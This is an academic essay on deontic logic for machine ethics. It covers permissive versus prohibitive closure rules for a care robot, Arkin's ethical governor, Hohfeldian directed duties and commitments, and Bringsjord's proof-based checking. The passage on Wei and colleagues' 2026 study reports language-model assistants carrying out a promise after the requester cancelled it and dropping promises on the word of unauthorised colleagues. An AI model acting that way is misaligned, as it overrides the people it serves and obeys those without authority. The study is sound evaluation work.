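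Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, uses this dilemma against the philosopher Joseph Raz, who regarded closure rules as analytic truths. In Raz's example, one person claims a service from another, and no law grants a right to it. Raz concluded that the judge must reject the claim. Navarro replies that any such duty must come from a legal source, since the definition of "permitted" cannot impose one. Some legal systems supply a source. Article 19 of Argentina's constitution permits whatever the law does not expressly prohibit, and criminal courts follow the rule that there is no crime without a law. Private law often has no equivalent, and a judge may award compensation for a harm that no rule had specifically forbidden. Spector (2013), in *La clausura interna de los sistemas normativos*, defends Raz, treating the closure rule as a theorem of deontic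 logic.

Navarro has the better argument for robots. A theorem about the word "permitted" would not show that opening the window is a good idea. An engineer who programs the permissive rule is deciding how the robot should behave, and that decision needs reasons like any other.

The engineer can't avoid the decision, however, and judges can't either. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, argues that American courts always have a tiebreaker in the burden of persuasion. Unless the law provides otherwise, whoever asks the court to do something loses if they cannot show that they are right. Critics object that the rules about who bears the burden can have gaps of their own. Capps answers that the same default then applies to that question too, so the regress stops. (*Mind the (Legal) Gap. Completeness and Closure of Normative Systems* disputes a stronger view, that the norms addressed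 to judges are complete as a matter of logic.)

The permissive rule lets a robot act unless there is a case against acting, while the prohibitive rule requires a case for acting. Capps's default resembles the prohibitive rule because its starting point is doing nothing.

### Six norms and ten actions

Suppose the nursing home gives the robot a new norm base:

- A. The robot must give Ann her medicine between nine and ten past.
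- B. It must not enter a resident's room without the resident's consent.
- C. It may enter a resident's room with the resident's consent.
- D. It must not give a resident medicine prescribed for somebody else.
- E. It may bring a resident a drink that the resident has asked for.
- F. If a resident has fallen, it must call the nurse.

At nine, Ann is in the lounge and has asked for a drink. Tom has told the robot that it may come into his room, and Mary has told it to stay out of hers. George has fallen in the corridor. Here is what each rule allows over the next ten minutes:

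| Action | Status under the norms | Default-permissive | Default-prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ann her medicine | Obligatory (A) | Yes | Yes |
| Call the nurse for George | Obligatory (F) | Yes | Yes |
| Bring Ann her drink | Permitted (E) | Yes | Yes |
| Enter Tom's room | Permitted (C) | Yes | Yes |
| Enter Mary's room | Forbidden (B) | No | No |
| Give Tom Ann's pills | Forbidden (D) | No | No |
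| Open the lounge window | Open | Yes | No |
| Cover George with a blanket | Open | Yes | No |
| Photograph Mary through her open door | Open | Yes | No |
| Tell a visitor what medicine Ann takes | Open | Yes | No |

The two rules give different results for the last four actions, and neither gives the right result for all four. The permissive robot covers George with a blanket but also photographs Mary. The prohibitive robot does neither, so Mary keeps her privacy but George stays cold.

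Now the home adds a seventh norm: the robot must not record or disclose anything about a resident without that resident's consent. Nobody has consented to either, so the permissive robot loses the photograph and the chat with the visitor, and its remaining six actions are all sensible. The prohibitive robot's answers stay the same, because it was already refusing both. Other choices for the seventh norm have very different effects:

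| Norm added to A–F | Actions allowed, default-permissive | Actions allowed, default-prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| No recording or disclosing without consent | 6 | 4 |
| The robot may cover a fallen resident with a blanket | 8 | 5 |
| The robot must stay beside a fallen resident until the nurse comes | 0 | 10 |

The general ban on recording covers photographs, sound recordings and any other recordings by inheritance, but the permission about blankets has to be specific. If the home had written "the robot may make a fallen resident comfortable", the program could not derive that the robot may use a blanket, because in SDL a permission to do something does not extend to every way of doing it. A default-prohibitive robot therefore needs a much longer norm base than a default-permissive one.

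The last row results from a contradiction. Suppose the nurse cannot reach George before quarter past nine, and the engineer has stored, as true in every world, that the robot cannot both stay with George and give Ann her medicine on time. Norm A and the new norm then conflict, which makes every formula provable in SDL. The permissive robot therefore does nothing, not even call the nurse. The prohibitive robot may give Ann's pills to Tom unless the program checks for a contradiction before relying on a proof.

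### Searches that run out of time

A proof search in first-order logic or DCEC may never end, so the robot has to stop it at some point, possibly before finding a proof that exists.

Suppose Ann asks for a painkiller, and showing that it is forbidden takes a long chain of facts about her prescriptions. If the search stops too early, the permissive robot gives her the pill. If the pill is instead safe, but showing that it is permitted takes an equally long chain, the prohibitive robot leaves her in pain when its search stops too early. More computing time makes a permissive robot more restrained and a prohibitive robot more active, so a permissive robot is most dangerous when it has little time to search.

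A model finder, a program that searches for counter-models, can reduce the guesswork. If it finds a model of Γ in which the action is not forbidden, no proof of a prohibition exists and the robot can stop looking for one. Bringsjord and colleagues propose giving human overseers a system that uses both theorem provers and model finders. The permissive robot could run both at once and treat an action as unforbidden only when it has found a counter-model. Some searches would still end with neither a proof nor a counter-model, and a model finder would have little to work with in DCEC, which does without models.

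A lack of facts can do as much harm as a lack of time. In the table, Mary had refused. If she hasn't answered, Γ contains neither her consent nor its absence, so the robot can't prove norm B's condition or the prohibition. The permissive robot then goes in, treating its ignorance about Mary as a gap in the norms. The engineer can prevent this by having the program assume that a resident has not consented until it has a record of her consent. The permissive rule would need a similar assumption for every fact that triggers a prohibition.

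### Doing nothing is not always safe

The prohibitive rule blocks actions, which is harmless only if the robot has no duty to act. Bringsjord and colleagues also require the robot to perform all the relevant obligatory actions, and finding these takes a separate search. If norm F required the robot to help a fallen resident, and the program ran out of time before proving that George needed a blanket, the robot would neglect its duty under either closure rule. The prohibitive rule would be worse, because the robot would also lack permission to fetch the blanket in case George needed it.

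The prohibitive rule also has to treat acting and refraining differently. Suppose the robot needed a proof of permission for omissions as well. Norms A–F imply neither that it may open the window nor that it may leave the window shut, so both would be forbidden, even though the robot must do one or the other. The rule therefore works only if omissions need no proof, which amounts to assuming that the robot may always do nothing. In a court this assumption is often reasonable, because dismissing a claim usually leaves people where they were, but if the robot does nothing, George gets colder.

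It may not be clear what counts as doing nothing. When automated reasoning gives no answer, Bringsjord and colleagues want the robot to suspend its behaviour while a team of humans works one out. If the robot is holding Ann upright, suspending its behaviour could mean standing still or letting go. The engineer has to choose a safe way to pause for each task and make sure that the norms permit it.

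### Which default people expect

What people infer about actions their rules don't cover seems to depend on the kind of rules they have learned. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols taught people moral rules and then tested these inferences. People who had learned prohibitions tended to infer that other actions were allowed, while those who had learned permissions tended to infer that other actions were forbidden. Gaus and Nichols call the first inference natural liberty and the second residual prohibition. In related experiments, people who learned one rule of each kind leaned towards natural liberty, but less so if the action might cause harm.

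This suggests that staff who read a list of prohibitions will expect the robot to use its initiative otherwise, while staff who read a list of approved tasks will expect it to do only those. An engineer could write the norms in whichever style matches the closure rule. Norms A–F mix the two styles, so different nurses may expect different things of the robot.

Those experiments were about rules for people, and people may judge robots by different standards. Malle and colleagues had participants judge a human or a robot that acted, or failed to act, in a moral dilemma. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that people viewed the situation differently when the agent was a robot. But every choice in such a dilemma does harm, so these judgments are a poor guide to what people expect when the norms don't mention windows. The finding about harm is more useful because it supports using different defaults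 for different actions.

### A default for each type of action

The home could permit everyday physical help by default and prohibit actions involving drugs, locks or private information by default. Together with norms A–F, these defaults would let the robot open the window and fetch the blanket, but not photograph Mary or discuss Ann's medicine. They give the right answer in all ten cases without a seventh norm.

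Somebody has to sort the actions into types, though, and some belong to two. Opening the window of the drug store is both everyday help and a security risk. When a software update gives the robot a new ability, the new action has no type until somebody assigns one. The engineer therefore needs a default for unsorted actions too. The prohibitive rule seems better for these, since the home can permit the action once it has considered the new ability.

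Another policy is to send every open question to a person. In the example, the nurse would get four questions in ten minutes while she was on her way to George. If the robot stores her answers as norms, she will get fewer questions over time. The robot still needs a default to follow while it waits for an answer, and for nights when nobody answers.

### Arkin's governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin used a stricter rule for military robots, but only for lethal force. His "ethical governor" is a separate stage at the end of the robot's control system. In Robohub's *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), he describes it as a "bolt on component" that grants or denies permission to fire. Each of its constraints is a prohibition or an obligation, with a condition written in propositional logic. When the robot proposes to attack, the prototype works as follows:

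1. It collects the constraints in force and the evidence about the target.
2. If the condition of any prohibition is true, it blocks the attack.
3. If no obligation's condition is true, it also blocks the attack.
4. Otherwise it searches for a weapon and a release position that violate no prohibition and keep the expected harm in proportion to the target's military importance. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

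If no norm covers an attack, the robot does not fire. Even explicit permission would not be enough, because the attack has to be obligatory. The conditions are all propositional, so the program can always finish evaluating them.

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone identified enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, it found a convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The drone had an obligation to engage enemy convoys and no prohibition applied, so the governor looked for a weapon release position. It chose one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

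Requiring an obligation protects people only if the obligations are narrow. The obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" also covers a convoy carrying prisoners. If nobody has written a prohibition for that case, or the sensors miss the prisoners, the robot attacks. Within a broad obligation, then, the governor is default-permissive. Arkin's answer is to limit the missions. He told Robohub that his group never tried to capture all the laws of war, and that such systems should work only in very narrow situations, such as clearing a building, where there are fewer cases to foresee. He also described the system as a proof of concept, not meant for use in the field.

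The group later adapted the governor to health care. The new version monitors people with early Parkinson's disease and their caregivers for trouble between them, such as shouting, and has a robot step in. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides.

A nursing home could borrow the military version's rule for medicines, so that the robot gives a drug only if it is obliged to and nothing forbids it. The robot would then not hand out pills just because no rule forbids it. But it also couldn't give Tom a painkiller that his doctor has said he may have whenever he wants one, because the doctor's instruction is only a permission.

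### Designs that keep silence separate

Several recent designs record silence as a verdict of its own instead of turning it straight into yes or no. They use AOPL, a language for authorisations and obligations that Gelfond and Lobo published in 2008. An AOPL policy can imply permitted(e) for an action e, or ¬permitted(e), or neither. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) gives the definitions:

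- What the robot does is strongly compliant if the policy entails permitted(e) for every action e in it.
- It is weakly compliant if the policy does not entail ¬permitted(e) for any action e in it.

A default-prohibitive robot must meet strong compliance, while a default-permissive one need only meet weak compliance. In the 2025 design, agents' behaviour modes can also change, so an engineer could require strong compliance at night, when no nurse is nearby, and only weak compliance by day.

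The program finds a policy's consequences by computing answer sets, each of which is a consistent set of conclusions that the rules support. This computation always ends if the list of objects and actions is finite. But a policy can have several answer sets. If two rules that allow exceptions conflict and the engineer has not ranked them, one answer set may permit an action while another forbids it. The action is then weakly compliant, so weak compliance, like weak permission in defeasible logic, can hide an unresolved conflict. The engineer can avoid this by checking that the policy is "categorical", meaning that it has exactly one answer set in every state.

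AOPL specifies authorisations and obligations separately, so an obligation to perform an action does not imply permission to perform it. *APIA* (2021), an earlier design for planning agents, defines a set of actions as strongly compliant overall if the policy permits every action in it and it meets every obligation. If an engineer writes an obligation to give Ann her medicine but forgets to authorise that action, the robot has no strongly compliant choice. If it gives the medicine, it acts without permission, and if it does nothing, it breaks its obligation. In SDL, the permission would have followed from the obligation.

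Two newer designs attach penalties to violations. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), planning agents reason about the penalties for non-compliance. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), the program penalises policy violations instead of ruling them out. An action that the policy doesn't cover incurs no penalty, so these agents are default-permissive unless the engineer also penalises weak compliance. If that penalty were small, the robot would prefer authorised actions but still fetch George's blanket. It would also photograph Mary if the reward for a complete record of the corridor were high enough.

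## Obligations and commitments owed to a particular person

A penalty for photographing Mary lowers the robot's score, but it doesn't record that the robot has wronged her. Similarly, "the robot ought to give Ann her medicine" in the care robot's norm base doesn't record whether the robot owes this to Ann, to her doctor or to nobody.

A directed obligation is one that an agent owes to a particular other, the counterparty, who can claim it. *In Defense of Directed Duties* (Jonker 2017) illustrates this with a promise. If I promise Stephanie that I will help her move house, I not only ought to help but owe it to her. If I don't turn up, I wrong her as well as doing wrong. Her new flatmate may be just as disappointed, but I promised the flatmate nothing. A robot needs to know the counterparty to work out who can excuse it from helping that day and who should get an apology.

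### Duties and claims

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. In its strict sense, a right is a claim against somebody, and it always comes paired with that person's duty. In the notation that Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, adapts from later work:

Right(Ann, robot, m) ↔ Duty(robot, Ann, m)

Ann has a claim against the robot that it give her the medicine exactly when the robot owes it to her to do so.

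Lawyers also use "right" to mean a privilege, which is the absence of a duty to refrain. Privileges have a direction too. Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, quotes Hohfeld's example of a man who owns a salad and contracts with Y never to eat it. He loses the privilege of eating it with respect to Y but keeps it with respect to everybody else. Similarly, Ann's "yes" can free the robot from its duty to her to stay out of her room, but during a flu outbreak the robot still has a duty to the manager to stay out. However, *Contracts for Interacting Two-Party Systems* (2012) reports that earlier writers found directed permissions troublesome because such permissions lack a clear counterparty.

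Hohfeld's last two senses, power and immunity, concern changes to claims and duties. A power is the ability to make such a change, so Ann has a power if she can release the robot from its duty. An immunity is freedom from somebody else's power. A power differs from a permission in that someone who acts without permission can expect a sanction, while someone who tries to change a duty without the power to do so changes nothing. If Tom tells the robot to skip Ann's medicine, he may have broken no rule, but the robot still owes Ann her medicine.

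### How the direction got lost

Stig Kanger, a Swedish philosopher, expressed Hohfeld's scheme in modal logic, and Lars Lindahl extended it. As Lindahl (2006) recounts, they combined two operators, "it shall be the case that" and "X sees to it that". If O means "it shall be the case that" and E_r means "the robot sees to it that", the robot's duty is written O E_r m.

The method then lists every position that other agents could be in. Given O E_r m, the nurse could also be obliged to see to it that Ann gets her medicine, permitted but not obliged to do so, or forbidden to do so. Kanger found 26 basic types of relation between two agents with respect to one act. Lindahl found 35 such types, and 127 in a finer classification. Sergot obtains 255 from the same logic.

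None of these types records the counterparty. Ann's claim that the robot give her the medicine is O E_r m, and so is her doctor's. Henning Herrestad and Christen Krogh called this the loss of direction, and in 1995 they added two indices to O, one for the bearer of the duty and one for the counterparty. With r for the robot and a for Ann, their definition is:

rOa(E_r m) = rO(E_r m) ∧ Oa(E_r m)

By Herrestad and Krogh's definition, the robot owes it to Ann to bring her medicine if the robot has an obligation to bring it and there is an obligation towards Ann that the robot bring it. Splitting the operator in this way let them keep an undirected obligation for cases where nobody knows whether there is a counterparty. But the two conditions can be met by different duties. For example, the robot might owe it only to the nurse to bring the medicine, while the nurse has promised Ann that the robot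 will bring it. Both conditions then seem to hold, so by the definition the robot owes it to Ann, though only the nurse promised her anything. Treating the operator indexed to both bearer and counterparty as basic avoids this problem.

### A promise to Ann's daughter

An index shows who the counterparty is, but not what makes someone the counterparty. On the claim theory, it is whoever can demand performance, and on the benefit theory, it is whoever the obligation is meant to benefit. These are usually the same person, but not always. Suppose Ann's daughter Clare asks the robot to take Ann for a walk at three, and the robot agrees. The counterparty would be Clare on the claim theory and Ann on the benefit theory.

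| What happens next | Claim theory: owed to Clare | Benefit theory: owed to Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Clare calls it off | The duty ends | The duty remains |
| Ann would rather stay in | The duty remains, although the robot may not take Ann out against her will | The duty ends, if a beneficiary can release the robot |
| The robot forgets | It owes Clare an apology | It owes Ann an apology |

The claim theory better explains why Clare can cancel the walk, since the robot made the promise to her. The benefit theory needs an extra principle to give Ann that power, because people can't usually cancel an arrangement just because they benefit from it. It also has to explain why the robot doesn't owe the walk to the nurse, who gets a quiet half hour while Ann is out. Sergot remarks that putting a beneficiary's name next to the operator doesn't explain what a beneficiary is.

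But the claim theory is hard to state exactly. Makinson, in *On the formal representation of rights relations*, suggested in 1986 that x owes y an obligation if, should x fail to meet it, y has the power to take legal action against x. For a moral code, y would be entitled to complain. There are two difficulties:

- If "should x fail" is an ordinary →, the whole condition is true whenever x does not fail. A robot that gives Ann her medicine would then owe it to everyone in the building.
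- People can start legal action without a good case. Tom can lodge a complaint about Ann's medicine, but that doesn't mean the robot owed it to him.

Markovich removes both difficulties by replacing the power with another claim and adding a necessity operator. In her definition, x owes it to y to see to something if and only if, necessarily, x's failure gives y a claim against the courts that they make x compensate for it. In the nursing home, the manager could stand in for the courts. Ann would then have a claim against the manager if the robot missed her dose, and Tom would not. Since this claim is itself a duty the manager owes Ann, the definition would have to be applied again and again without end, so Markovich stops the regress at the highest court of appeal. Her definition describes how claims behave without reducing them to anything simpler, which fits Hohfeld's view that they cannot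 be reduced.

Her version also covers people who can't act for themselves. German law distinguishes the capacity to have rights (Rechtsfähigkeit), which everyone has, from the capacity to change them (Handlungsfähigkeit). If Ann has severe dementia, the robot still owes her the medicine, but somebody else has to complain for her and decide whether to release the robot from its obligation.

Sergot thinks it is more helpful to treat claimant and beneficiary as two separate notions than as rival theories of a single notion. An engineer can keep them separate by storing both names. The robot would then ask Clare, the claimant, whether it may skip the walk, and ask Ann, the beneficiary, whether she wants to go.

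### The life of a commitment

Many of the robot's directed duties will begin with something it says and end with something a resident says. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact, model such duties as social commitments. A social commitment is a directed and often conditional obligation that recognised acts can create, discharge, release or cancel. Cristiano Castelfranchi gave an influential account in 1995, and Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999) represents commitments as objects with a fixed form and a set of operations.

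The commitment C(debtor, creditor, condition, result) means that the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition comes true. For example, C(robot, Ann, dry, walk) means that the robot owes Ann a walk if the rain stops. Singh's own version also includes the "context", the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes. Here, the context is the nursing home.

| Operation | Effect | Who performs it |
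|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment begins | The debtor |
| Detach | The condition comes true, so the commitment becomes unconditional | Whoever or whatever makes it true |
| Discharge | The result comes about and the commitment ends | The debtor |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, within the context's rules |
| Release | The debtor no longer has to deliver | The creditor or the context |
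| Delegate | A new debtor replaces the old one | The old debtor, the new one or the context, depending on the version |
| Assign | A new creditor replaces the old one | The creditor or the context |

Yolum and Singh, in *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus*, treat commitments as fluents, so events can create or end a commitment just as they can lock or unlock a door. Suppose that at two o'clock, while it is raining, the robot promises Ann a walk if the rain stops. Let c stand for the conditional commitment C(robot, Ann, dry, walk) and u for the unconditional C(robot, Ann, ⊤, walk).

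1. happens(promise, 14:00) and initiates(promise, c, 14:00). (create)
2. holds(c, 14:20), because nothing has terminated c.
3. happens(rainStops, 14:30). This event terminates c and initiates u. (detach)
4. holds(u, 14:40), because nothing has terminated u.
5. At 14:45 Ann says she would rather stay in: happens(decline, 14:45) and terminates(decline, u, 14:45). (release)
6. ¬holds(u, 15:00), because nothing has initiated u again.

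At three, the robot does not owe Ann a walk and has not broken a promise. Line 6 relies on axioms for showing that a fluent does not hold. Yolum and Singh include such axioms, but DCEC does not.

Line 5 depends on who is speaking. If Tom had said that Ann would rather stay in, his remark would not have terminated u, but it would have given the robot a reason to ask her.

In Yolum and Singh's system, an event that brings about a commitment's result discharges the commitment, so if the nurse takes Ann out, the robot's commitment counts as discharged. That is fine if Ann only wanted a walk, but not if she wanted the robot's company. Their basic commitment also has no deadline, so a robot that keeps putting off the walk never violates it. *Tosca* (2017) describes Cupid, a language that adds deadlines. In the paper's example, a merchant's quote creates a commitment to a customer. The commitment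 expires if the customer doesn't pay within ten time units, and the merchant violates it if the customer pays but the merchant doesn't ship within five. For Ann, an engineer could let the promise expire if it is still raining at four, and count it as violated if the rain stops and half an hour passes without a walk.

Letting a debtor cancel is also risky, because a robot could cancel every promise it was about to break. Singh leaves restrictions on cancellation to the group's policies, and Yolum and Singh note that a cancelled commitment usually leads to a new one that compensates for it. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by contrast, commitments can't be broken. The robot can commit to doing task A if the human presses one button and task B if the human presses the other, and once a button is pressed, it has no other action available.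 The robot makes such a commitment if it expects the human to be rational enough to use it, because the human then knows how to get either task done. This gives robots a reason to make promises, but a care robot must be able to break a commitment when necessary, such as by breaking off a walk if George falls.

Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, wrote that after more than a decade of research, practical take-up of commitments was "yet to come". They blamed shortcomings in the modelling languages and proposed new axioms that handle data and clock time.

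### Adding a counterparty to DCEC

An undirected O doesn't specify to whom a duty is owed, so it can't support operations such as release. Suppose that in one nursing home the robot owes Ann her medicine because she asked for it, and in another it owes the medicine to a doctor who ordered it. O m is true in both homes, but Ann's "not today" ends the duty only in the first. So a rule based only on O m can't determine whether the duty has ended, or to whom the robot should apologize if it fails to deliver the medicine. Singh makes the related point that nobody can release the traditional "ought", because it has neither a creditor nor a context.

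DCEC's obligation operator, O(a, t, φ, χ), has no place for the counterparty either. One could add a place, so that O(a, b, t, φ, χ) means that at t, a owes it to b to do χ if φ. The rest could work like this:

- **Creation and release.** A fluent owes(a, b, f, α, t′) records that a owes b the action α at time t′ if fluent f holds. A promise by a initiates it. A release terminates it only if b, or somebody authorised to act for b, performs the release.
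- **From record to duty.** If owes(a, b, f, α, t′) holds at t, infer O(a, b, t, holds(f, t), happens(action(a\*, α), t′)).
- **From owing to ought.** From O(a, b, t, φ, χ), infer O(a, t, φ, χ). DCEC's existing rule R14 can then turn the duty into an intention.
- **Apology.** If a still owed b the action at t′, the condition held and a did not perform it, then a owes b an apology.

Because a fluent persists until something ends it, the engineer would no longer have to restate a duty for every moment. The third rule must hold in one direction only. If Ann and her doctor both have a claim to her taking the medicine and Ann releases the robot, its duty to her ends, but it still has a duty to the doctor and so still ought to offer the medicine.

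The sketch has the same problem with closure as DCEC. A robot that believed at half past two that it would owe Ann a walk at three would keep that belief after she released it from the obligation. The fluent can also hold only simple conditions. It can't represent a promise to call Clare if the nurse believes Ann is unwell, because the condition is a belief, and beliefs are formulas, not fluents.

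### Two promises for three o'clock

Suppose the robot has promised Ann a walk at three and promised Tom it will read him a letter at three. It can't do both. Whether this produces a contradiction depends on how the logic defines owing.

Sergot thinks a definition that Lindahl proposed in 1994 shows much promise. Let W(Ann, r) mean that the robot wrongs Ann. The robot owes Ann a walk if, necessarily, it wrongs her if she doesn't get one. Sergot adds a sentence S, meaning that something bad has happened, with the axioms that wronging anyone implies S and that S is not inevitable. With a for the walk and b for the reading:

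1. □(¬a → W(Ann, r)) (the promise to Ann)
2. □(¬b → W(Tom, r)) (the promise to Tom)
3. □(¬a ∨ ¬b) (the robot cannot do both)
4. □(W(Ann, r) ∨ W(Tom, r)) (lines 1, 2 and 3)
5. □S (line 4, since wronging either of them implies S)
6. ¬□S (axiom)

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so in this logic the robot's two promises cannot both be binding, although people often make incompatible promises. The axiom that something bad is always avoidable rules out conflicting obligations, as SDL's no-conflict axiom does, even when the robot owes them to different people.

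Markovich's semantics avoids the contradiction by giving each pair of bearer and counterparty its own set of ideal worlds. In the worlds ideal for what the robot owes Ann, she gets her walk, and in those ideal for what it owes Tom, he hears his letter. These can be different worlds, and no rule combines the two duties into an impossible one. A conflict within a single pair is still a contradiction, because each pair must have at least one ideal world. This would happen if the robot promised Ann both a walk and a game of cards at three.

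Because each duty is owed to a particular person, the robot can also try to resolve the conflict. At half past two it can ask Tom whether four o'clock would suit him. If he agrees, he releases the robot from the old promise, the robot makes a new one, and it wrongs nobody. If Tom has a visitor at four, the robot can ask a volunteer to take over the reading. If it has to break one of the duties, it can tell whom to apologise to. With two undirected obligations, a program could detect the conflict but could not identify whom to ask.

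Knowing whom each promise is owed to does not determine which one the robot should break if neither Tom nor Ann gives up their claim. Tom's promise may matter more because his letter is from the hospital, or Ann's may because she has been waiting all week to go outside. The engineer still needs a ranking of the promises or a nurse to decide, and should have the robot check its diary before it promises anything.

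### Who can release an artificial agent in practice

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models keep track of the person they have made a promise to. The models were chat assistants in a simulated workplace, not robots, but the problem is the same as with Tom and Ann. In a typical episode, Alice asked the assistant to book a room once the agenda was final, and the assistant promised to do so in a reply the researchers had written in advance. Somebody then cancelled the request. This could be Alice, a colleague she had named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. A later message announced that the agenda was final.

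Of the 1,440 episodes, 1,080 counted towards the results, and six models ran each of those. Wei and colleagues distinguished two errors. In an unauthorised release, the model dropped the promise on the word of someone who had no power to release it. In an override, the model carried out the promise even though the creditor or her delegate had released it.

When the instructions didn't specify who could cancel, the models made different errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, booked the room in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled. It typically acknowledged her message, then booked the room anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this when Alice cancelled directly, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to. gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague cancelled and in 100% when Alice's manager did. Some of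 these promises may have been forgotten, since Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled.

Giving the models a paragraph explaining that only the requester or her delegate could cancel helped the larger models a great deal. Strict accuracy, which also counts whether the model tells Alice what it has done, rose from 50% to 81% for gpt-6.1-sol. The paragraph did little to reduce the small models' overrides. Giving the models a record that showed whom they owed the promise to, but not whether it was still in force, made overrides more common in three of the four models that had a serious problem with them. Gemma-4-12B's override rate rose from 53% to 74%, apparently because the record still listed the commitment as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the record also included her release, the rate fell to 32%.

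Wei and colleagues then had the models keep their own ledger of promises. Overrides almost disappeared in four of the five models tested this way. But without the paragraph about who could cancel, the models also recorded releases by people who had no power to grant them. With both the ledger and the paragraph, gpt-6-luna's accuracy was 83%, compared with 49% with the paragraph alone. The gains for the other models were smaller and less certain.

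This is good evidence for the design of commitment logics, where the fluent records the creditor and whether the commitment is still in force, and the axioms determine who can end it. The experiment suggests that a system needs all three. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67% of runs. A nursing home should plan for this case, because Tom should not be able to reinstate a walk that Ann has called off.

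Two experiments with robots studied trust, which is related to commitment but distinct from it. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), subtitled "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", 80 students worked with a robot that searched for cubes carrying the symbols they needed to crack a code. The experiment varied the robot's competence and attentiveness. If residents react as the subtitle describes, they may go on trusting an attentive robot that keeps forgetting its promises, so their trust would be a poor measure of whether it keeps them. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust Recovery* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people sort boxes with a robot that makes a mistake and apologises either plainly or with a joke. They rate their trust in the robot and whether they would use it again. The robot has promised them nothing,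 and the experiment compares ways of apologising without testing whether it matters who receives the apology.

### Can a robot owe anybody anything?

All of this assumes that the robot owes the obligation, which is convenient for a program but may not be true. The nursing home may owe Ann her walk, and the robot may be only the means of providing it.

Singh's framework makes it easy to count the robot as a debtor, because an outside observer can tell whether an agent has kept a commitment without knowing anything about the agent's mind. The agent may also be a group, such as a company. If a company can owe someone a delivery without having a mind, it seems arbitrary to say that a robot can't owe someone a walk.

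The comparison with companies also suggests the best reply, since a company has money to pay compensation and staff to answer complaints. Markovich defines owing a legal duty as being someone a court can make pay compensation for failing to fulfil it, and a robot that owns nothing can't compensate anyone. Some philosophers also tie directed duties to the respect that people owe one another as sources of claims. On that view, a robot that can't respect Ann can't owe her anything or sincerely apologize to her.

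Another difficulty is that a robot's obligation to a person can imply that the person owes something to the robot. Sergot derives from Lindahl's definition, with a few further assumptions, that if x owes it to y to see to something, then y owes it to x not to prevent it. He finds this entirely plausible, and it is for two businesses with a contract. But if the robot owes it to Ann to see to it that she takes her medicine, she would wrong the robot by refusing to take it. An engineer can soften this by requiring the robot only to offer the medicine, but Ann would still owe it to the robot not to stop it from offering. Anyone who thinks that robots have no claims must either reject the principle or deny that the robot owed Ann the obligation.

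The practical argument against robot debtors seems stronger than either of these. Under Yolum and Singh's axioms, a debtor can delegate a commitment without the creditor's agreement, which cancels the commitment and creates a new one with a new debtor. If the robot can be a debtor, the nursing home can delegate to it the commitments owed to Ann and then owe her nothing. She would be left with a claim against a machine that cannot pay her and that the home may be about to replace.

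It is safer to record the home as the debtor, C(home, Ann, dry, walk), and give the robot a separate duty to the home to carry out the walk. The robot's maker normally owes the home a working robot, so if a fault prevents the walk, Ann can take it up with the home, and the home with the maker. For this to work, the home has to decide which promises the robot can make on its behalf, and accept that when Ann tells the robot she would rather stay in, she has told the home.

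## Checking an action by proof

A program has to decide before each action a robot takes whether the norms allow it. The default-prohibitive method that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2006 divides this work between people and programs.

### The 2006 method

1. People choose an ethical code for the robot. They can mix theories, for example by weighing costs and benefits when setting doses of painkillers but applying fixed duties to mercy killing.
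2. They translate the code into a deontic logic. They also add formulas for general truths, such as how "later than" works, and for the robot's surroundings, such as the hospital's floor plan.
3. Engineers program that logic's rules of proof.
4. Before each action, the program searches for a proof from all these formulas that the action is permissible. The robot acts only if the program finds one.
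5. If the search settles nothing, the robot stops and a team of people takes over.

Bringsjord (2006), in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, gave this reason for the last step: "machines are such dim reasoners". Provers have improved a great deal since then, so the reason is now much weaker. But even a perfect prover can't derive a verdict that the code doesn't imply, so somebody still has to decide those cases.

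### Two robots in intensive care

In the example from Bringsjord and colleagues' 2006 paper, Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. It could end her life support without authorisation (*term*) so that five people on waiting lists can have her organs. Robot 2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. It could delay the drug (*delay*) to save the hospital money.

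They rate the four possible outcomes with symbols instead of numbers, to avoid suggesting that only a sum of benefits matters:

| | Robot 2 gives the drug on time | Robot 2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 continues life support | +!! (best) | − (bad) |
| Robot 1 ends life support | −! (very bad) | −!! (worst) |

The hospital can choose among four codes, J, J\*, O and O\*, where O is only a label. Obligations use Horty's operator ⊙, so ⊙[R1]term means that Robot 1 ought to see to it that its patient's life support ends.

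- J → ⊙[R1]term
- J\* → (J ∧ ⊙[R2]delay)
- O → ⊙[R2]¬delay
- O\* → (O ∧ ⊙[R1]¬term)

For each code, a program then asks whether the best outcome is provable:

| Query | Outcomes if the robots obey the code | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| J ⊢ +!! | −! or −!!, depending on Robot 2 | No |
| J\* ⊢ +!! | −!! | No |
| O ⊢ +!! | +!! or −!, depending on Robot 1 | No |
| O\* ⊢ +!! | +!! | Yes |

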